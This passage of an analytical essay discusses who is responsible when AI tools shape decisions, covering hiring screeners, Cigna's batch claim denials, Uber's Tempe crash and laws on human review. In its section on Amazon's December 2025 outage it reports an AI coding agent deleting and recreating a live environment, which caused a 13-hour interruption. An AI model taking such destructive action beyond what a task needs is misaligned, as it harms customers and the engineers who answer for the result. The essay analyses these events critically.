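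Walton defines authorship as exercising judgement, and being able to answer for it, at five points: the purpose of the system, the standard for a good output, the checking of each output, the decision to act on it, and the final result. Someone far removed from the recruiter can set the purpose and standard. A doctor who uses AI to draft notes, for example, follows standards for medical records that her profession set and that she adopted when she joined it. She then checks each draft against what happened in the consultation and signs it. Walton contrasts this with a firm that acquires a definition of merit merely by buying software.

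Defenders of meaningful human control, a design standard for keeping AI systems answerable to people, might say that they already require this, because a system under such control must respond to the relevant moral reasons and a tool with a poor definition of merit does not. Walton replies that even a correct standard may be one that nobody chose. For example, a support team may let software sort customers' requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition that everyone would accept but nobody decided to adopt. Walton also rejects a weaker requirement from Zeiser, who holds that a decision belongs to someone if it reflects value judgements that that person could explain and endorse. The recruiter might defend "high performer" fluently if asked, but Walton holds that someone must actually have faced the choice and made it.

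The example of the support team seems to count against Walton. If the definition is right and the requests reach the right people, it is hard to say who was wronged by the missing judgement. The requirement is also hard to check, because a reader who thinks about the standard and one who clicks through a form may leave the same record. The problem also arises without AI. A recruiter may have inherited "five years' experience" from an old job advertisement and never asked why five. Walton accepts that simpler statistical models can also carry an unexamined standard, but argues that fluent AI makes such a standard harder to notice.

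Walton's case also does not show that responsibility has disappeared. Walton describes the gap as a missing act, not a missing person, and says the firm had a duty to make the judgement when it chose and configured the tool. If so, the firm neglected that duty, and we can blame those who should have carried it out. The recruiter may share some of the blame if she had the time and standing to question the definition, but not if her job was only to compare applications with it.

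Walton is more persuasive about what ordinary checking leaves out. The screening team's catch rate measures how many of the 50 suitable applicants the reader recovers, so it depends on someone having already decided what "suitable" means. If that definition came with the tool, which had learned it from the people the firm hired over the past ten years, some of the 750 "unsuitable" applicants might be labelled that way only because they don't resemble those people. A reader who applied the definition perfectly would uphold all those rejections, and adding more readers who applied it would not change the result.

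## How responsibility divides among many people, and where blame lands

At least five parties contributed to the rejection of the inventory lead's application. One company trained a language model that doesn't connect her job title with stock control. A supplier built the screening tool on that model and tested it on other kinds of vacancy. An executive bought the tool and moved two of the three readers to other work. The team leader set the score below which the tool marks an application "reject". The remaining reader left the mark in place.

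Each of the five can blame another. The model maker didn't set out to build a hiring tool, the supplier told its customers to have a person check the results, and the team leader had to use the tool he was given. These excuses may all be true, yet any of the five could have got the applicant an interview.

### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about government, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the policy through. He preferred to judge each person by whether their acts or omissions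 contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had errors, the makers had left out the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models, testing was poor, and hospital staff had grown used to meaningless error messages. Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

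Thompson's method works reasonably well for the screening team, because five parties are few enough to question separately. It is harder to apply to a model maker with thousands of employees, none of whom decided anything about job titles. But an applicant needs to know whether the company took reasonable care, and an organisation can answer that even if no individual employee can. She seldom needs to know which engineer chose the training data.

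### How much each person caused

The excuse that it would have happened anyway is sometimes correct. Suppose the three readers had decided each application by majority vote and had rejected the inventory lead 3–0. If any one of them had voted for her, she would still have lost 2–1. Under a simple test of causation, a person caused an outcome only if it would have been different had they acted differently. By that test, none of the three readers caused the rejection, which is absurd.

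The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that avoids this result. A person's degree of causal responsibility is:

1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice decides the outcome. In the 3–0 vote, one other reader has to switch. The vote is then 2–1, and either remaining vote to reject is decisive. So *k* is 1 and each reader's degree is 1/2. Someone who played no part in causing the outcome has a degree of 0.

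Under the screening team's actual rule, any one of the three readers could overturn a rejection. When all three let a wrong rejection stand, each could have reversed it without anyone else acting differently, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. A third possible rule would let any one reader reject an applicant.

| Rule, when all three readers reject | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each reader's degree | Sum of the three |
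|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reader can rescue the applicant | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The majority decides | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Any one reader can reject the applicant | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The degrees do not have to add up to one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Under the rescue rule, a reader can't reduce her causal responsibility by pointing out that two colleagues also missed the error. Her degree would be 1 whether she was the only reader or one of thirty. A court that divides compensation between a supplier and its customer needs a different measure, because the payments have to add up to the loss.

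The same reasoning extends to everyone who shaped the decision. If the model maker, the supplier, the executive, the team leader and the reader could each have got the inventory lead an interview by acting differently, each has a degree of 1, and the degrees add up to 5. The degrees can differ, as when three readers decide by majority but all copy the tool's mark. A different mark would change all three votes, so the mark has a degree of 1, while each reader has a degree of only 1/2.

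The formula measures causation, not fault. If one reader on the panel had voted for the inventory lead, the rejection would have been 2–1, and the two who voted against her would each have a degree of 1 instead of 1/2, even though they would have done nothing worse than in the 3–0 vote. The formula also doesn't account for how much time each reader had. And the number of changes depends on how we describe the case. Moving two readers to other work is one change if we count the executive's decision, but two if we count the missing readers.

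Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what people knew. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of causal responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But before firing, each marksman had a one-in-ten chance of killing the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

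An executive who knew that the screening team's three readers each caught 60% of errors independently would expect the cut to decide the outcome for about 17 of the 50 wrongly rejected applicants each month. If we count only the cases that the cut alone decides, the executive's degree of blame is about one-third for each of the 50. If all three readers used the same faulty summaries, the cut would decide only about 5 cases, and the degree of blame would be one-tenth. An executive who never measured the readers' performance might claim to have expected no harm. Chockler and Halpern note that in a legal argument, what a person should have known may matter more than what they knew. Their measure doesn't account for whether the executive had a good reason for the cut.

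### Many responsible people instead of none

If five parties each have a degree of 1, it seems odd to worry that nobody is responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, the opposite of a responsibility gap. By responsibility he means answerability, which is being someone others can properly ask to justify what they did. A person is answerable for a harm, he proposes, if two conditions hold:

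- the person caused the harm;
- the person already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition requires fault. Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Every driver has an obligation to guard against accidents, so the lorry driver has to answer to the child's parents even though he was careful. He can answer briefly, perhaps by telling them that he did everything he could and that the accident was beyond his control. If he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family and so wrong them further.

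Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do something we had reason to do, even with a good excuse, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener argues that, for the driver, answering to the family is part of the next best thing. He presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to such cases and admits that the argument is not conclusive.

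Other philosophers reject it. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the careful driver's judgement was sound. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because Shoemaker could accept that the driver ought to speak to the family while denying that this makes the driver responsible for the death.

Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. For a fatal accident with an autonomous vehicle, he lists the engineers who wrote the control software, the team that tested it on unusual situations, the compliance officers, the people who designed the alerts, and the users. He sees the real difficulty as dealing with this abundance of responsibility in practice.

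The inventory lead's case partly supports Kiener. The team leader and the reader clearly had an obligation to guard against wrong rejections, and so did the supplier, which sold a tool for choosing applicants. It is less clear that the company behind a general-purpose language model was obliged to guard against misread job titles. If it wasn't, Kiener's second condition isn't met. The company might still be answerable on other grounds, since his conditions are meant only to be sufficient for answerability.

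His argument also doesn't address much of the earlier dispute about responsibility gaps. Someone who is answerable in his sense can still escape blame by showing that they took due care. If all five parties did so, the inventory lead could still question them but would have nobody to blame, and philosophers such as Danaher and Sparrow would still see a gap. Kiener offers her a right to an answer without first having to prove that someone was careless, which is valuable to a person who can't see inside the employer's process. But each of the five may answer truthfully about their own part and refer her to the next one for the rest.

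In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that responsibility includes a joint duty to find problems and make sure somebody is assigned to solve them. She draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Young studied exploitative labour conditions, where people who contribute to an injustice can each plead ignorance, hide behind their employer or say they are powerless against market pressure. Her "social connection model" keeps individual liability and adds a responsibility for everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust arrangement, including those who merely benefit from it.

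This suits errors that follow a pattern. If the tool misreads the job titles of people who worked in warehouses, each rejection looks like a small mistake, but together the rejections may shut a whole group of workers out of better jobs. The five parties have reason to fix the pattern even if nobody is culpable for it. The risk is that when everyone shares a duty, nobody is assigned to carry it out, and the teams of AI agents did better with a single safety lead. Apel's version partly addresses this risk because it makes people responsible for ensuring that somebody assigns the tasks.

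### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a harm, they rarely share the blame as evenly as they share in causing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

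One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised because the autopilot normally did it. The pilots made serious mistakes, but accounts that blame only the pilots leave out the design decisions that gave them control in an emergency with little preparation.

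The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. A test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for times when its own system was driving. Some months earlier, it had also cut the operators in each test car from two to one. Vasquez had spent much of the journey looking at her phone.

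The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with their tendency to become complacent. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

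Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. An operator who was watching would probably have had time to brake, so she had more control than the term suggests and deserved some of the blame. But other changes might also have saved Herzberg, including working emergency brakes and a second operator. Aviation researchers had known for decades that people lose vigilance when they watch a mostly reliable system. Uber could therefore have foreseen that an operator left alone for hours would stop paying attention, yet only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

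Something similar could happen to the screening reader. If the software stores her username with each rejection but doesn't record who decided to cut two readers, an investigator who opens the file will find only her name. She was also the last person to handle the application, which makes her omission easy to picture. The executive's decision came months earlier and affected thousands of applicants, so it is harder to connect with any one of them.

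### Reviewers in name only

Elish's crumple zone can arise by accident as a system grows, but the legal and technology scholar Ben Green warned in 2022 that policy can also create one deliberately. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rested on an untested belief that people can provide it. He argued that people usually can't do this well, partly because of automation bias. Requiring a human reviewer then makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it lets the agency and the supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

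Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all, and show evidence that its reviewers could catch the errors it expected them to catch. The public could then scrutinise the case before the agency went ahead. The screening team, for example, would have to measure the reader's catch rate before relying on her as a safeguard. A reader who catches 30 of 50 errors is still useful, but an employer that advertises her as protection against all 50 is misleading people.

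Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply Green's criticism to the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. They coined the title by analogy with greenwashing, and use it for language that presents an AI system as favorably as possible by mentioning a human without explaining what that human does. The loop originally described remote-controlled machines, in which sensors sent information back to a person, who sent instructions out to motors. A decision about a job applicant has no such return path. The everyday sense is weaker still, because a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is giving you information and doesn't normally expect you to act.

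A company can exploit this ambiguity. An employer might truthfully tell applicants that there is a human in the loop when that person receives a weekly list of rejections that have already gone out. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports that. They add that some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to give a person a nominal role.

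*Humanwashing* also cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and they appeared where the AI outperformed the people. This comparison is demanding, since a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still beat an unaided person. The finding still undermines the assumption that adding a person to a good AI system must improve its decisions. However, *Humanwashing* is an argument about language and doesn't measure how often companies mislead people in this way.

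Buddeberg gives a more constructive test of whether a reviewer can take responsibility for a decision. The reviewer must be able to understand the AI's recommendation, which requires knowing how the system works, and to weigh the moral and legal considerations in each case. She must also have enough time for a proper review. The screening reader with twenty seconds does not, so she fails the test.

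The American health insurer Cigna became the best-known example of reviewers having too little time. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that company doctors were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments Cigna would cover for it, and sent the mismatches to a doctor to sign off in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal documents they obtained, doctors used the method to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the screening reader would finish her month's 800 rejections in 16 minutes.

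Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software that did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

The reply has some merit. Matching codes against a list may not need a doctor's judgement in every case, and denying a claim for a test already done does not deprive the patient of the test. But the patient may have to pay for it, and the reply does not show that a doctor considered whether that patient needed it. If the list alone decided the claims, Cigna could have defended the list itself, whereas a doctor's signature suggests that somebody looked at the case. The absence of AI makes the example more useful here, because the problem was how the company arranged the review, which a cleverer system would not have fixed.

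Blame also landed differently than in Tempe, with most of the criticism going to Cigna and hardly any to the doctors who clicked. This may be because the reporters had documents showing how the whole process worked, whereas a patient with a single rejection letter would have seen only a doctor's name.

### Amazon's outage of December 2025

Two disputes at Amazon show how hard it can be to establish what went wrong when AI tools are involved, even within one company. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, went down. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used to track their spending (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption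 lasted 13 hours.

Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but in this case the engineer did not need it. The employees described another incident in recent months, also without a second approval, that involved an older AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

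Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. The interruption had affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and no customers had contacted Amazon about it. The fault was a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), which Amazon said could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon considered AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

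The two sides also disagreed about the other incident. Amazon first said it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service" and then, in its rebuttal, called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. These statements are consistent with one another and with the employees' claim that an AI tool was involved, but not with the newspaper's claim that the event happened at AWS.

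After the December outage, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says these safeguards are hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was merely user error, but peer review also catches user errors, and companies often add precautions after an incident without conceding that their absence caused it. Amazon said it acted because it insists on learning from its operations, not because the outage was serious.

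Most of what the two sides say about the cause can be true at once. The outage probably wouldn't have happened if Kiro had chosen a less drastic change, if the role had been narrower, or if a second engineer had looked at the plan. If so, each of those factors has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. "User error, not AI" treats them as competing explanations. Amazon is right that too broad a role is dangerous whatever tool uses it. But a role only determines what a tool is able to do, so it can't explain why the tool deleted the environment. Neither account gives the error rates that would show whether a human engineer would have been as likely to delete it.

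"User error" also leaves unclear who the user was. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions or known whether they were broader than expected. Blaming that engineer for the role's permissions would make them a crumple zone. Amazon didn't name anyone, though, and it responded by changing the process.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, including one of nearly six hours that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note cited a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers. It mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors, as well as new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".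 According to the article, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who ran the meeting, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

Amazon denied this, saying that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon repeated its denial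 of the sign-off rule to Fortune.

Other reports complicate the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting, and a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV (2026), relying on documents seen by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. During the reset, engineers had to have two people review their work before any change and use a formal tool for documentation and approval.

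These accounts may be compatible. Amazon could have required two people to review every change to a critical system and still truthfully denied adding a rule about AI or engineers' seniority. If so, the denial is accurate but gives outsiders a poor idea of how much the review had changed. The deleted reference is also ambiguous, since someone may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

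According to the documents NDTV describes, the two largest disruptions had different causes. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an incident that the AI tool Q helped to trigger. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV's account does not link this much larger loss to AI.

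Job cuts may also have contributed. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate staff in October 2025, mostly middle managers according to Roytburg, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. Neither account is strong evidence, because the engineers could see their own workloads but not the cause of every incident, and Amazon has an interest in denying a link.

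Developers were also under pressure to use the tools. Rosner-Uddin reports that Amazon had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. One Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people were coming to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is a single anonymous opinion, but it fits what experiments have found about people who work with a mostly reliable aid. If managers reward using a tool and nobody rewards catching its mistakes, it is unfair to blame only the engineer for missing one.

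Amazon has since moved away from such targets, at least officially. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that they can do harm when they become targets. He still expects them to track useful results for some time. He would prefer to judge engineers by long-term outcomes but admits that these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Judging people by outcomes is fair only if they have some control over how the work is reviewed. If a manager sets a release date that leaves no time for a second look, an outage may count against the engineer who shipped the change, while the manager gets credit for meeting the date.

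## What the law requires of organisations and reviewers

An employer does not usually break the law just by misjudging an applicant. If the screening tool misreads "inventory lead" and the reviewer lets the rejection stand, the applicant unfairly loses an interview, but in most places she cannot sue over the mistake alone. She may have a claim if the mistake is part of a pattern that disadvantages, say, older applicants, or if the employer broke the rules on using software to make decisions about people.

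Most of those rules govern how an employer reaches a decision, and several do not apply yet. Some give small organisations relief based on the size of the whole organisation, so a company with 5,000 employees does not qualify just because only four of them screen applications.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relief for small organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | None |
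| Automated decisions under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | None |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Exempt if below three thresholds |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 | No exemption, but human review on request only as far as "commercially reasonable" |
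| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, for hiring tools | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Lower maximum fines |
| US federal discrimination laws | In force | Exempt below 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination |
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | In force for financial firms | Fewer requirements for smaller and simpler firms |

### When a person's part in the decision counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards, such as human intervention on request.

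Much therefore depends on what "solely" means. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities treated a decision as solely automated if the human review is only token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The screening reader has the authority, but if she spends twenty seconds on a red mark and a summary that the tool wrote, she is not considering the relevant data, and her employer is probably making solely automated decisions.

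Dutch courts have tested this kind of review in a case about Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its risk team investigated such cases and that at least two employees had to agree. A district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court found that the human role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. An employer defending the screening team would likewise need evidence of what its reader does, beyond a log of her approvals.

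In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's batch rejections of claims go ahead. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and signing off an algorithm's output plausibly fell short of that.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency had not made the decision.

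By the same reasoning, the screening tool's "reject" mark could be the automated decision. The rate at which the reader agrees with the tool is weak evidence of whether the employer draws strongly on it. A perfect reader would uphold 750 of the 800 rejections, or 93.75%. A reader who catches 60% of the errors and reverses no correct rejections would uphold 770, or 96.25%. Someone who never opened an application would uphold all 800. An agreement rate in the mid-nineties might come from excellent or mediocre review, so a regulator would have to look at how the reader works.

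The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with a test that explicitly addresses the quality of review. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means automated evaluation of things like a person's performance at work. A tool that scores applicants is profiling them, so the reviewer's part has to be substantial. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it, and courts have had little time to interpret it.

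The Act also makes the consequences of failing the test less serious for employers. An employer can now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, unless it relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British employer with a token reviewer could therefore comply by admitting that its rejections are automated and offering these safeguards.

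In California, proper human review takes a tool outside the rules altogether. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply when a business makes a significant decision without "human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

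The hurried screening reader fails on the second point. Her employer would have to notify applicants before using the tool and, on request, tell them how the tool processed their information. The employer would also have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, unless the tool solely assesses applicants' ability to do the job, works for that purpose, and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Smaller businesses are exempt if they have annual revenue below about $28 million, process the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people or households a year, and don't get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The screening team's 12,000 applications a year would not reach the 100,000 threshold on their own.

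If human review exempts an employer from a rule, the employer has a reason to overrate its reviewers' role. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city counts only tools whose output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules people's conclusions. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, but an applicant can't tell whether they used no such tools or decided that their recruiters' discretion put the tools outside it.

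### Colorado's wider test

An organisation cannot avoid Colorado's AI law merely by having a person review the output. The state's first AI act, passed in 2024, never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

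The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whether to hire someone. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The screening tool clearly meets both conditions for the applicants whose rejections the reader never examines. The law firm ZwillGen thinks her employer might be able to argue that the tool had no material influence if she read every application and formed her own view.

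The state's draft regulations would make that argument harder to make. Crenshaw (2026) describes the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The draft would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Every rejection the screening reader upheld would trigger this presumption, which the employer could rebut with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

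Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. It also covers a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion independently, so employers have less reason to pay for human review. He is right that agreement does not prove influence, as the figures for the perfect reader show. But only the employer can produce evidence of how its reader reached her conclusions, so requiring it to do so seems reasonable. A record of her judgement made before she saw the mark would be good evidence. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, and they may differ from the draft.

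A more serious weakness is that the statute itself excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If the employer switched off the "reject" marks but kept the faulty summaries, it could fall outside the law and still turn away the 15 people whose experience the summaries omit.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU AI Act regulates the overseer's working conditions more directly. It classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and divides responsibility for human oversight between the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it.

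Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the employer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The employer must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

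The screening reader can already override the tool. The employer would have to add training on the tool's errors, so the supplier has to know and disclose them. If nobody has tested the tool on warehouse jobs, the reader cannot learn from the instructions that the tool misreads "inventory lead".

The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is probably the least useful, because warnings have worked poorly in experiments. An employer could comply by showing reviewers a slide about it while leaving the red mark where it is. The requirement for "support" could matter more, because a reader with twenty seconds for each application plainly lacks it. But the Act sets no minimum time or catch rate, so a supervisory authority would have to decide how much support was necessary.

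Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The word "separately" should rule out a second person who only countersigns. The two reviewers are still not fully independent, since both may misjudge the same blurred photograph. The rule does not cover hiring tools that only read applications, so the Act would allow the screening team to keep its single reader.

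These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even then, they will generally not cover a system already on the market unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore use the same version of its tool for years without being subject to Articles 14 and 26, though they might apply if the supplier rebuilt the tool on a new model.

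Small employers have the same oversight duties as large ones but face lower maximum fines. A large company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. These articles do not apply yet, so no court can have judged a reviewer under them.

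Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is stricter about the review itself. The reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not "default to the system output". She must also know the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. A reviewer who sees only the tool's summary would not meet this definition, because the original application is the primary evidence.

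However, the employer has to provide this review only to people who ask for it after an adverse decision, and only as far as is commercially reasonable. The routine reading of 800 rejections need not meet the standard. If one rejected applicant in ten asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the team would need about 13 extra hours a month. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the state's August draft would also have required an independent reviewer where feasible. In the screening team, one of the two readers who now do other work might fill that role.

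### Who is liable

In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline then refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

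Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information that a customer relied on. It would help an applicant who missed a deadline because the employer's chatbot gave the wrong date, but it would not help the inventory lead much, because nobody gave her false information. The tribunal also did not have to judge the quality of human review, since no person had checked the chatbot's answer.

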